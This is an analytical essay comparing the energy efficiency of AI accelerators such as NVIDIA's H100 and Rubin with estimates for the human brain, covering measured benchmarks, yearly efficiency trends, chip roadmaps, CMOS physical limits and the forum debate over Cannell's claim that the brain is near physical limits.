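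MLPerf Power tests run for at least 60 seconds and use an external power meter for all but the largest systems. Tschand and colleagues' 1,841 results from 60 systems include a data-centre machine that used 8.7 millijoules per picture to classify images with ResNet, an older, heavily optimised model. ResNet-50, the usual version, needs about 8 billion FLOPs per picture, so the machine performed roughly 9 × 10^11 operations per joule, probably on 8-bit integers. This is much more efficient than the language models above, probably because ResNet's weights are small enough to stay on the chip.

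Tschand and colleagues also found that the energy efficiency of two language models, GPT-J and Llama 2, improved more than a hundredfold in about a year of submissions. No chip improved that fast, so the early results must have been far below what the hardware could do.

Comparisons between makers depend on the workload too. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The xPU-athalon*, studied eight accelerators, including GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD, Google's TPU, and specialised chips from Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova. They recorded the power that six of them drew while running Llama 3.1 8B:

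| Accelerator | Power in decode, share of rating | Power when idle, share of rating |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 and H100 | 50–60% | 20% |
| AMD MI300X | 80% | 20% |
| SambaNova | 75% | 40% |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 100% | 80% |

Intel's Gaudi, the sixth platform, idled at 30%. Golden and colleagues calculated that, for a 70-billion-parameter model, the Cerebras chip, which stores the model's weights next to its arithmetic units, gave the best combination of speed and energy at small batch sizes. GPUs, SambaNova and the TPU caught up at large ones. Because of its idle power, the Cerebras machine has to be busy about a third of the time to match the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s. Small differences between platforms mean little, because the study's power figures came from different instruments on each platform, and it used an older Gaudi and, for the power figures, an older SambaNova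 chip.

In *Intelligence per Watt*, a Stanford-led study, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) scored models by accuracy divided by average power. They ran over 20 small models on 8 accelerators with a million real chat and reasoning questions, one question at a time. Between 2023 and 2025, the best score for hardware a person could own rose 5.3-fold, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7.

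Accuracy per watt doesn't account for time, so a chip that draws half the power but takes twice as long doubles its score without saving any energy. Accuracy per joule does account for time, and it rose 18-fold because newer chips also produced answers faster.

The same study found that data-centre chips scored at least 1.4 times higher than personal machines such as Apple's M4 Max when running identical models. The real gap is probably larger. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested one question at a time, which removes the data-centre chips' main advantage. They also counted only the GPU's power on the Mac, while NVIDIA's board readings include the memory.

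### How far does Rubin's tenfold claim hold up?

NVIDIA projects that Rubin will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell, for prompts of 32,000 tokens and answers of 8,000.

Tests on real hardware have since given a range of figures. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports 5.4 times the performance per megawatt on DeepSeek R1, measured on engineering samples in July. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out NVIDIA chips, measured ten times as many tokens per megawatt. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports more than ten times the throughput per watt on work done by AI agents. NVIDIA measured a gain of up to 30 times on DeepSeek V4-Pro, at 160 tokens per second per user.

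The chip alone can't explain gains this large. Rubin has 2.3 times Blackwell's dense 4-bit peak per watt, but only 1.6 times its memory bandwidth per watt. The rest of the gain must come from using the hardware better, and the speed required for each user matters most. Near its top speed per user, the older machine can serve only a few users at once, so its energy per token rises sharply. The ratio can therefore be 30 at a demanding speed and much smaller at a slower one.

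### Energy per answer

People and models both take the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest with 15 problems in three hours. Yang and Armour found that models that solved at least 80% of recent AIME problems used between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours of GPU energy per correct answer. A student needs to solve 12 problems to reach 80%. If that takes the full three hours, the student's 20-watt brain uses 60 watt-hours, or 5 per correct answer.

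| Who or what | Energy per correct answer | With overheads |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, one workstation GPU | 1.5 Wh | 2.6 Wh |
| GLM-4.7, eight H100s | 50 Wh | 85 Wh |
| Student who solves 12 of 15 | 5 Wh, brain only | 25 Wh, whole body at 100 W |

The models' energy figures use Google's overhead factor of 1.7, which may not suit a single workstation. The table leaves out the energy of training the models and raising the student. It also overstates the average contestant's efficiency, since few students solve 12 problems. Some of the 2025 problems may have been in the models' training data. With these caveats, the energy use of the better models and that of a very strong student's brain are within a factor of a few of each other, and the least efficient model uses ten times as much as the student's brain.

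In ordinary conversation, the models use less energy than the brain. In Chung and colleagues' tests, the average chat answer was 717 tokens long, or about 540 words at three quarters of a word per token, and took 184 joules on a B200. A speaker's brain, at about 6 joules per word, would use about 3,200 joules for the same number of words. That is about 17 times what the models used, or 10 times with Google's overhead included.

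Models can do this on chips with a far lower FLOP/J than the middle estimate for the brain because they use so little arithmetic. Qwen 3 32B wrote about 7,000 tokens for an average reasoning answer, which takes 4.5 × 10^14 FLOPs. In the 12 minutes the AIME allows per problem, a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform 7 × 10^17, about 1,600 times as many. The brain may spend much of that on other work during an exam, or 10^15 FLOP/s may be more than mathematics needs.

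## How fast is efficiency improving, and when would the gap close?

Leading AI chips have gained roughly 30% to 40% in FLOP/J each year. If that continues, a successor to NVIDIA's Rubin will match the middle estimate for the brain, 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J, around 2029 in 4-bit arithmetic. In FP32, chips that improve 40% a year from the M1 Ultra's efficiency will match it around 2038. Since 2022, though, the leading chips have kept up that pace in FP8 but not in FP16, where the gain from the H100 to Rubin is about 12% a year. At that rate, the FP16 gap would take 27 years to close.

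### Measured trends

| Trend | Machines | Number format | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koomey's law, 1946 to 2000 | Computers of all kinds | Mixed | 59% | 1.5 years |
| Koomey's law, after 2000 | Computers of all kinds | Mixed | 29% | 2.7 years |
| Epoch AI's 2023 study | 43 machine-learning chips, 2010 to 2023 | FP32 | 26% | 3.0 years |
| Epoch AI's later figure | Leading GPUs and TPUs | Unstated | 40% | 2.1 years |
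| AI supercomputers | 57 of the largest, 2019 to 2025 | 16-bit | 34% | 2.4 years |

Koomey's law is named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, who measured how many computations machines perform per kilowatt-hour. The doubling times in the table come from Ho and colleagues. Koomey's *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* puts the later doubling time at 2.6 years, and AMD's data for 2008 to 2016 fit that trend almost exactly.

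Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling around 2000. Until then, halving a transistor's dimensions halved its capacitance and let engineers halve its voltage, so each switch took about an eighth of the energy. Below a certain voltage, transistors leak too much current when they are off, so voltage stopped falling in step with size.

Epoch AI's 2023 study divided each chip's FP32 speed by its TDP and found that this ratio doubled every 3.0 years for machine-learning chips and every 2.7 years for a larger set of general GPUs. FP32 ratings mostly leave out the matrix units, so this trend understates the progress that matters for AI.

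The 40% figure comes from Rahman (2024), *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, which tracks the leading chips instead of the whole field. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated on 18 November, gives both a 40% annual gain and a doubling time of 2.7 years, but 40% a year doubles efficiency in 2.1 years, and a 2.7-year doubling time is only 29% a year. It also reports that NVIDIA's B200 from 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, a gain of about 32% a year, which is closer to the slower figure.

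In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) measured the efficiency of whole machines that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. They divided each system's peak dense 16-bit performance by the power its data centre required, including servers, networking and cooling. Efficiency rose 1.34-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43). Almost all of the gain came from newer chips, because data-centre overheads were already low and improved by less than 5% a year.

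The extra equipment lowers a system's FLOP/J, but it doesn't slow the growth rate if its share of the power stays constant. Timing is a likelier reason why systems have improved more slowly than chips. The leading system of January 2019 used the V100, a chip from 2017, and the leading system of March 2025 mostly used the H100, a chip from 2022. The chips came out five years apart and the systems just over six. A 40% annual gain over five years becomes about 31% a year when spread over the longer period. The confidence interval also includes 40%, so the two rates may not differ.

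### Turning a growth rate into a date

If efficiency grows by a fraction g each year, it is (1 + g)^t times higher after t years. Setting this equal to the gap and taking logarithms gives:

years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(1 + g)

For Rubin in FP16, the gap at the middle brain estimate is 22-fold. If efficiency improves 40% a year, closing it takes 3.09 ÷ 0.336 = 9.2 years. The table gives the results for other gaps, using dense peak ratings and 1,800 watts for Rubin.

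| Starting chip and format | Brain estimate | Gap | Years at 40% | Years at 34% | Years at 26% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, 4-bit | 10^15 FLOP/s | 2.6× | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Rubin, FP8 | 10^15 FLOP/s | 5.1× | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Rubin, FP16 | 10^15 FLOP/s | 22× | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| M1 Ultra GPU, FP32, 100 W | 10^15 FLOP/s | 240× | 16 | 19 | 24 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 10^17 FLOP/s | 260× | 17 | 19 | 24 |

Because efficiency growth compounds, even large errors in the brain estimate move the date by a limited amount. At 40% a year, each factor of ten adds or removes about seven years. On Carlsmith's low estimate, Rubin is already ahead in every format except FP32. The high estimate requires 5 × 10^15 FLOP/J, slightly more than the limit that Ho and colleagues estimate for CMOS chips, so present technology may be unable to reach the efficiency in the last row.

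The M1 Ultra came out in 2022, so at 40% growth a year the gap would close 16 years later, in 2038. Counting the whole computer's power makes the gap 540-fold and moves the date to about 2041. Apple has kept up with this pace so far. The M5 Ultra of August 2026 gets an estimated five times the M1 Ultra's FLOP/J at the wall, a gain of about 45% a year. But most of that gain came from the new matrix units, which Apple can add only once, and the two chips' FLOPS ratings are probably for different number formats.

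The FP32 efficiency of Apple's GPUs has improved unevenly. In tests at KTH, it rose 2.2-fold from the M1 in 2020 to the M3 in 2023, or about 30% a year. Chips improving at that rate from the M1 Ultra's level would match the brain in 2043. From the M1 to the M4 in 2024, the gain was only 1.6-fold, or 12% a year, which would move the date to 2070. Part of that 27-year difference may be because the M3 and M4 were tested in different computers.

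The gap would take longer to close when a chip has to fetch its weights from memory for a single user. In that case the brain is about 230 times as efficient as Rubin, assuming it has 10^14 synapses that each receive one spike a second. Progress depends on memory bandwidth per watt, which rose from 4.7 gigabytes per second per watt in the H100 to 10.7 in Rubin, or 23% a year. At that rate the gap would close in about 27 years.

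### Have chips kept up since 2022?

If chip efficiency had grown 40% a year for four years from the H100's level, a 2026 chip would be 3.8 times as efficient as the H100 in every format. The table compares that projection with the dense ratings of Rubin, at 1,800 watts, and AMD's MI455X, at an estimated 2,000 watts.

| Format | H100, 2022 | 40% trend for 2026 | Rubin | MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
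| FP32 | 9.6 × 10^10 | 3.7 × 10^11 | 7.2 × 10^10 | 1.6 × 10^11 |
| FP16 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 5.4 × 10^12 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 2.5 × 10^12 |
| FP8 | 2.8 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 9.7 × 10^12 | 1.0 × 10^13 |

Both chips nearly match the trend in FP8 but reach less than half the trend value in FP16. Rahman lists Meta's in-house accelerator, MTIA, at up to 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP/J in FP16 in 2024. Rubin, two years later, is only slightly more efficient.

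Extrapolating each format separately gives very different dates. In FP16, Rubin's gain over the H100 is 1.6-fold in four years, or 12% a year. At that rate the 22-fold gap would close in 27 years, around 2053. In FP8 the gain is 36% a year, and the 5.1-fold gap would close in about five years. FP32 efficiency fell by a quarter, so on that trend the gap would never close. If Rubin draws 2,300 watts, as one investment bank has reported, the FP16 gain drops to 5% a year and the gap would take about 65 years to close.

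These differences mostly reflect how NVIDIA divided the chip among formats, so none of the three rates measures the underlying technology well.

Mixing formats causes a worse error in the other direction. Rubin's 4-bit rating is 14 times the H100's FP16 rating, which looks like growth of 93% a year. At that rate, a chip would match the brain in about 18 months. But most of the 14-fold gain came from the change of format, which a chip maker can make only once, and Epoch AI's November overview says formats have little or no room to shrink further.

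Reassigning chip area also has a limit. According to SemiAnalysis' *Jensen math changes every year*, NVIDIA raised the 4-bit speed of its Blackwell Ultra by over 50%, partly by replacing many of the FP64 units with FP4 and FP6 units. Once the FP64 units are gone, the next chip needs another source of improvement.

### NVIDIA's plans for 2027 and 2028

NVIDIA's next chip, the Rubin Ultra, is due in 2027 and is no more efficient than Rubin by its listed specifications. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia enterprise GPU and CPU roadmaps* lists it at 100 petaFLOPS of 4-bit inference and 3,600 watts. Both figures are double Rubin's because the package holds four GPU dies instead of two, so sparse 4-bit efficiency stays at 2.8 × 10^13 FLOP/J. Memory bandwidth rises to 32 terabytes per second, but bandwidth per watt falls 17%.

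Rubin Ultra would look 28% more efficient than a 2,300-watt Rubin, although its own power could rise too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* attributes the 2027 improvement mainly to fitting more GPUs into each rack.

A new design called Feynman follows in 2028. TweakTown's *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'* (2026) reports that it will stack silicon vertically to increase density and improve communication between components. Shorter connections should save energy, but NVIDIA has published no efficiency figure. If Rubin Ultra brings no gain, Feynman would need about twice Rubin's efficiency to return to a 40% trend in 2028. In dense 4-bit arithmetic, that would be 3.8 × 10^13 FLOP/J, below the middle estimate for the brain.

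NVIDIA's plans have been a good guide to the arithmetic speed of its finished products. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on AI hardware, recorded the 2025 plan for a Rubin rack as 3.6 exaFLOPS in FP4 and 1.2 in FP8. The finished rack has almost exactly those ratings, and its memory is faster than the planned 13 terabytes per second. The plan also claimed 3.3 times the performance of a Blackwell Ultra rack, but that figure matches Rubin's sparse rating divided by Blackwell Ultra's dense one. The ratio between their dense ratings is 2.3.

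These plans don't reach far enough to support a forecast for the 2030s. According to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026), NVIDIA extended its roadmap in 2024 to cover 2027 and in 2025 to cover 2028. In 2026 it added detail but didn't extend the roadmap further.

### Industry forecasts for transistors

Forecasts for transistors extend much further into the future and are less encouraging. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) is a long-range forecast by chip engineers. Its *More Moore* report (2020) sets a target of cutting energy per switch by at least 30% with each new manufacturing generation, every two to three years. But it forecasts a cut of only about 11% per generation from 2020 to 2034, because voltage and capacitance are now falling slowly. Over the five steps between six generations, energy per switch would fall to 0.89^5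 = 0.56 of its starting value, a 1.8-fold efficiency gain in 14 years.

Frank and Lewis (2022), in *Continued Efficiency Scaling of General Digital Compute via Reversible Computing*, interpreted the 2022 edition's data as showing only a twofold gain by 2037, or about 5% a year. They were arguing for a different kind of circuit, so they had a reason to emphasize slow progress, but the 2020 figures support the same conclusion. At that rate, better transistors alone would take about 20 years to close even Rubin's 2.6-fold gap in 4-bit arithmetic. Rubin's 3.4-fold gain over the H100 in FP8 took four years, so most of it must have come from changes in chip design.

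Transistors are also approaching their minimum size. The 2020 roadmap projected that they would stop shrinking around 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* covers a newer plan from imec, a Belgian chip research centre, and reports that the spacing between transistor gates will stop shrinking in 2030. It also reports that chipmakers now introduce a new generation about every three years instead of every two. The 0.3 nm in the title is the name of a generation, not the size of any part of the transistor.

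The US Department of Energy has a far more ambitious goal, which Kaarsberg (2024) describes as a 1,000-fold improvement in the efficiency of microelectronics over two decades. That means doubling efficiency every two years, which is almost exactly Epoch AI's 40% a year. Extending the 40% trend for 20 years means assuming that the industry will meet a target for which the department set up a special research programme.

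In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu forecast when GPU speed would level off. They fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all progress in FP32 speed. They then extended both trends until transistors could shrink no further, at 0.7 nanometres or somewhat above, and cores could not be built from fewer transistors. In the median case, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and the number of cores stops growing in 2033. Speed levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

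The largest chips are already in that range. Rubin is rated at 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s in FP32, partly because it has two full-size dies in one package, and the MI455X is rated at about 3 × 10^14. A chip at the top of the forecast range that drew Rubin's 1,800 watts would still reach only 5.6 × 10^11 FLOP/J, 90 times less than the middle brain estimate.

That figure doesn't set a limit for AI chips because the forecast excludes matrix units, which reach 1.75 × 10^16 FLOP/s in FP8 on Rubin. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also left out 3D chip designs, which NVIDIA plans to introduce with Feynman, and did not model heat directly.

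## What physical limits apply to present chips, and how close is the brain to them?

Chips of the present kind could probably achieve about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/J in 4-bit arithmetic before reaching physical limits, give or take a factor of five. That is about 240 times Rubin's dense peak and 94 times the middle estimate for the brain. The brain uses between ten and two thousand times the minimum energy that conventional hardware would need for the same work, and several hundred thousand times the thermodynamic minimum.

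### The cost of one operation

Ho and colleagues start from the fact that a CMOS chip spends most of its energy on switching transistors and on charging the wires between them. Their formula for one operation adds the two:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The maximum FLOP/J is one divided by the smallest possible value of this sum. Nobody knows that value exactly, so the table below gives a range for each quantity. The last column is the geometric mean of each range's endpoints.

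| Quantity | Range for an ideal 4-bit chip | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 1.7 × 10^-19 J |
| Switches per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F | 6.3 × 10^-11 F |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Wires charged per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

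The estimated energy per switch is 10 to 100 times the Landauer limit of about 3 × 10^-21 joules, because a transistor that stored a bit with energy near the limit would lose it to thermal noise almost at once. The lowest estimate of the number of switches is for a bare 4-bit multiplier of 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time, as is typical in working chips. The highest estimate allows ten times as many transistors for control logic, with nearly all of them switching.

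Wires are harder to improve. Their capacitance has stayed near 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre in industry roadmaps since 2007. Better insulation could cut it at most fourfold, and such insulators are often too brittle for chip making. Spacing the wires out would also help, but signals would have to travel further, and even light covers only 16 centimetres per cycle at the H100's clock speed. Ho and colleagues still allow for a tenfold reduction in capacitance. They note that an H100 needs about 240 nanometres of wire per switching transistor, five times the spacing between transistor gates, and assume the same ratio at smaller spacings.

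Voltage matters most because switching energy rises with its square. Chips run at about 0.7 volts. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but its "on" current would then be only about four times its "off" current, and error correction would use up the energy saved. Some studies of real circuits find that energy use is lowest at around 0.2 volts, because at lower voltages transistors switch more slowly and leak current for longer.

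Leakage is negligible in this calculation. An H100's 80 billion transistors would leak 520 watts if they were the older flat type, but the fin-shaped transistors now in use leak about a hundredth of a watt in total.

With every quantity at its middle value, the switches use 5.2 × 10^-17 joules per FLOP and the wires 5.5 × 10^-17, which gives 9 × 10^15 FLOP/J. The published estimate is lower, with a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J, because Ho and colleagues drew values at random from all the ranges many times and computed the sum each time. When the energy for either part is high, it dominates the total, and a low value for the other part can't offset it. They drew on a logarithmic scale, so that 30 to 300 switches was as likely as 300 to 3,000, and let some quantities vary together. The results have a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five each way.

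The paper makes an arithmetic error in the limit from wires alone. It lists 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/J, which is what the inputs give if the voltage isn't squared. Squaring it gives 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. The headline estimate seems unaffected, since sampling the inputs independently with the voltage squared gives an average of roughly 5 × 10^15 FLOP/J.

### How much room do the chips of 2026 have?

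Ho and colleagues compared their ceiling with the H100 in FP16. They assumed that energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so the 16-bit ceiling is a sixteenth of the 4-bit one, or 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J. That is 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J. The 4-bit ceiling is 240 times Rubin's dense 4-bit peak, so by this measure four years of progress have not narrowed the gap.

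That is odd for a chip with 14 times the FLOP/J. It happens because, under the squared rule, switching from 16 to 4 bits accounts for a 16-fold gain, which is more than the whole improvement. Real chips gain only four- to ninefold from the switch, because only their multipliers follow the rule. The next table shows the remaining room for improvement under the squared rule and under a rule in which energy is proportional to bits.

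| Chip and format | Room left, squared rule | Room left, proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 207× | 830× |
| H100, FP8 | 415× | 830× |
| Blackwell (GB200), 4-bit | 560× | 560× |
| Rubin, FP16 | 130× | 530× |
| Rubin, FP8 | 120× | 240× |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 240× | 240× |

The 4-bit rows are the most reliable because they need no rule. Between Blackwell and Rubin, the remaining room for efficiency gains shrank from 560-fold to 240-fold. If Rubin draws 2,300 watts instead of 1,800, about 310-fold remains. If efficiency improves 40% a year, 240-fold would last about 16 years.

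The squared rule may still hold at the ceiling itself, where a chip would consist of little besides multipliers. In that case, FP16 has much less room to improve than 4-bit arithmetic, and Rubin is already within a factor of 130 of that ceiling.

### What the ceiling leaves out

The estimate covers digital chips that store bits as electric charge, lose nearly all of that energy as heat, and keep memory separate from logic. Ho and colleagues therefore exclude analog circuits, optical links, computing inside the memory, reversible logic (which recovers the energy of a bit instead of discarding it) and engineered materials such as carbon nanotubes. Machines that use these technologies could exceed the ceiling without contradicting the paper.

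The ceiling also leaves out memory traffic. It assumes wires only as long as those inside an arithmetic unit, which is fair for an upper bound but makes the bound very hard to reach in practice. At the ceiling, one 4-bit operation uses 0.0002 picojoules. Ho and colleagues put a read from main memory at about 5 picojoules per bit, so fetching one 4-bit weight would take as much energy as 94,000 operations. Imitating 10^14 synaptic events a second by fetching a weight for each would take 2,000 watts, a hundred times the brain's power, before the chip did any arithmetic.

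With that caveat, the ceiling is 9,400 times Carlsmith's low estimate of the brain's efficiency and 94 times his middle one. Even with the uncertainty in the ceiling, the middle estimate is almost three standard deviations below it, so arithmetic alone is very unlikely to stop CMOS chips from reaching that estimate. The high estimate, 5 × 10^15 FLOP/J, is slightly above the ceiling, so CMOS chips are about as likely as not to reach it in 4-bit arithmetic. If imitating the brain at that level of detail needs 16 bits, the squared rule puts the ceiling 17 times below the high estimate.

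### Cannell's case that the brain is near its limit

In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI hardware and neuroscience on the forum LessWrong, argues that the brain is already within about an order of magnitude of the physical limit for its kind of computer. The ratios above instead treat the brain as a fixed target well below what physics allows. Cannell is interested in how much further hardware could improve after AI matches people. If brains were a million times less efficient than physics allows, hardware could still improve a million-fold after matching them, but if brains are close to the limit, most of the possible improvement will be used up by the time a chip is as efficient as a brain.

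According to Cannell, a bit held with no more energy than the Landauer limit flips at random about half the time. The chance of an error falls as e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy holding the bit and kT is the scale of thermal noise. At 0.1 electronvolts, a bit fails about once in a hundred switches. Cannell takes 1 electronvolt, or 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, as the energy needed for a reliable bit. His footnote gives one error in 10^25 switches at that energy, but the formula gives one in 6 × 10^16. Reaching one in 10^25 takes about 1.5 electronvolts, which makes little difference here. The 1-electronvolt figure is also almost exactly in the middle of the range that Ho and colleagues use for a transistor switch.

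Cannell then treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which pays that price to pass a bit along. This comes to roughly 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre, or 100 femtojoules per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), close to what real chips use. The brain has about a million kilometres of axons and dendrites, which carry perhaps 10 bits a second:

10^18 nm × 10 bits/s × 10^-19 J per bit per nm = 1 W

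For synapses, the energy limit depends on precision. An analog device multiplies by letting many particles through at once, and the result is noisy because each crosses at random. Cannell calculates that a precision of β bits takes about 2^(2β) particles. Eight bits takes about 65,000 particles at about 0.1 electronvolts each, or 10^-15 joules per operation. At 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second, that is 0.1 to 1 watt.

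Wires and synapses together need up to 2 watts, and Cannell estimates the brain's power budget at 10 watts. He notes that about 10^5 ions cross the receiving membrane in a typical synaptic event, as the formula predicts.

GPUs do worse than the brain, mainly because of memory. Reading the 10^15 bits of a brain-sized network across 3 centimetres of wire would take about 3,000 joules, so doing it a hundred times a second would take 300 kilowatts. In a brain, the weights stay in place and only the neurons' outputs have to travel. There are about ten thousand times fewer outputs than weights.

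Cannell also expects little more from transistors. He cites a forecast that GPUs at the end of miniaturisation will be only about three times as efficient as those of 2021. This can be reconciled with a 207-fold ceiling because the forecast concerns the energy of each switch, while most of the room for improvement that Ho and colleagues find comes from using fewer switches per operation and much lower voltages.

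### Wires

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (April 2023) drew over a hundred technical comments. Of Cannell's arguments, his tile model of the energy used to send signals along wires fared worst in the discussion.

Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, set out the main objection in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). He argued that thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for sending a bit. A wire on a chip loses energy because each bit charges or discharges it, and the loss is proportional to the square of the voltage. Chips run their wires at about 500 millivolts because transistors need that much to switch, but a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a signal clearly above its own noise. Running the wires at the lower voltage would cut their losses by a factor of about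 500,000.

Byrnes thinks the tile model gets the right answer for present chips by coincidence, because the ordinary formula gives a similar number at today's voltages. The figures of Ho and colleagues support his view. At 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre and 0.7 volts, the ordinary formula gives about 98 femtojoules per bit per millimetre of wire. At the bottom of their ranges it gives 0.2, which is 50 times less than the lowest figure Cannell considered possible for such a wire. Another participant, spxtr, calculated a loss of 0.05 femtojoules per millimetre in a real coaxial cable.

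A commenter traced the tiles to work by Cavin and Zhirnov, who used them as a shortcut for estimating the energy needed to copy one switch's output to several neighbours in the densest possible chip. They used the ordinary formula for long wires.

Cannell called his use of the word "fundamental" regrettable and restated the claim as a trade-off, in which a wire can use less energy if it is thicker or slower. Coaxial cable, for example, is efficient but far too thick for a chip. He still thinks it is significant that insulated nerve fibres and copper wires lose similar amounts of energy, about 5 × 10^-21 joules per bit per nanometre, even though evolution and engineers reached these values separately.

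Byrnes doesn't expect low-voltage wires soon, because they would need a tiny voltage converter at each transistor or a new kind of switch. So the two agree about chips in the near future but disagree about what physics forbids, and Byrnes has the stronger argument about the physics.

### Erasing a bit

The second dispute concerns the factor of about 50 between the Landauer limit and Cannell's 1 electronvolt. The pseudonymous DaemonicSigil argues in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that Cannell confuses the energy that holds a bit in place with the energy that must be lost in erasing it. A bit is like a ball in one of two valleys with a hill between them. The hill must be high enough to stop the ball from drifting across, but a carefully controlled device could lower the hill, tilt the ground so that the ball rolls to the chosen side, and raise the hill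 again, recovering nearly all the energy it put in.

DaemonicSigil worked through such a scheme in *Time and Energy Costs to Erase a Bit* (2023) and found that energy on the order of kT is enough for high reliability. Cannell objected that this was an average over many erasures and did not show that a particular bit can be erased reliably. DaemonicSigil replied that only the energy is an average and that the scheme fails about once in 10^15 attempts, but the two never agreed.

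DaemonicSigil and Cannell did agree about existing machines. Present chips dissipate the whole energy of a bit each time they erase it, and DaemonicSigil accepts that this takes about 1 electronvolt. Cannell, who had sometimes left out the qualifier, accepted that he should speak of "limits for conventional computation". Without it, a reader who hears that the brain is near the thermodynamic limit will conclude that nothing could ever do much better, which Cannell doesn't claim.

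### Does a synapse need thousands of molecules?

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose arguments about AI risk Cannell was trying to rebut, had estimated that the brain operates at about half a million times the thermodynamic limit. In the prize thread, he asked how the brain could be anywhere near that limit. Each spike releases some 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules at a synapse and lets thousands of ions through the membrane. The cell must then pump the molecules and ions back, and every one of these steps is irreversible.

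Cannell replied that a synapse does far more than pass on a bit. It stores a weight, multiplies the incoming signal by it, adjusts the weight as the brain learns, and amplifies the result. He said that doing all this digitally would take 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more, each using about 1 electronvolt, plus several times that for wires. Yudkowsky answered that this didn't explain why the job needs so many molecules, and that a multiplication accurate to two decimal places shouldn't take 100,000 times as much energy as erasing a bit.

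DaemonicSigil made the same point by calculating that a digital device that multiplied two 8-bit numbers and erased only its inputs would need about 0.32 electronvolts, against about 6,000 in Cannell's analog estimate. Cannell objected that this ignores the wiring and internal steps of any multiplier that engineers could build. He seems to be right for irreversible hardware. Scaled to 8 bits by the squared rule, the ceiling of Ho and colleagues works out to about 5,300 electronvolts per operation, close to Cannell's figure although they used a different method.

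The choice of 8 bits is the weaker step, because the number of particles grows fourfold with each extra bit. The minimum energy therefore depends heavily on a synapse's actual precision.

| Precision of a synapse | Particles per event | Least energy per event | Power at 10^15 events a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 65,536 | 1.0 × 10^-15 J | 1.0 W |
| 6 bits | 4,096 | 6.6 × 10^-17 J | 0.07 W |
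| 4.7 bits | 676 | 1.1 × 10^-17 J | 0.01 W |

At the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues measured, Cannell's formula gives a minimum energy for the synapse about a hundred times lower than at 8 bits, and the ions that cross the membrane look wasteful after all. Cannell grants that most synapses are well below 8 bits, but argues that the few precise ones dominate the average and that learning needs more precise weights than inference does. Both points are reasonable, but nobody has measured enough synapses to say whether they account for the factor of a hundred.

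Physicists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed for Carlsmith's report were also divided. Jess Riedel thought it "very unlikely" that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), and mentioned biological systems that use billions of molecules to convey about 5 bits. David Wolpert leaned the other way, arguing in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020) that a brain uses so much energy that one should presume evolution has heavily optimised its energy use. The two views are compatible, since evolution can only optimise the components available to it.

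### Are synaptic events comparable with FLOPs?

A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) raises an objection that would hold even if Cannell's physics were perfect. FLOPS describe what a whole machine can do for its user. A chip rated at a million FLOPS can take any million pairs of numbers each second and return a million correct results, but a million synaptic events per second don't guarantee that the brain can do the same. Each event might be as efficient as physics permits while the brain as a whole wastes most of them, much as a large artificial network can often lose many of its connections without changing its behavior.

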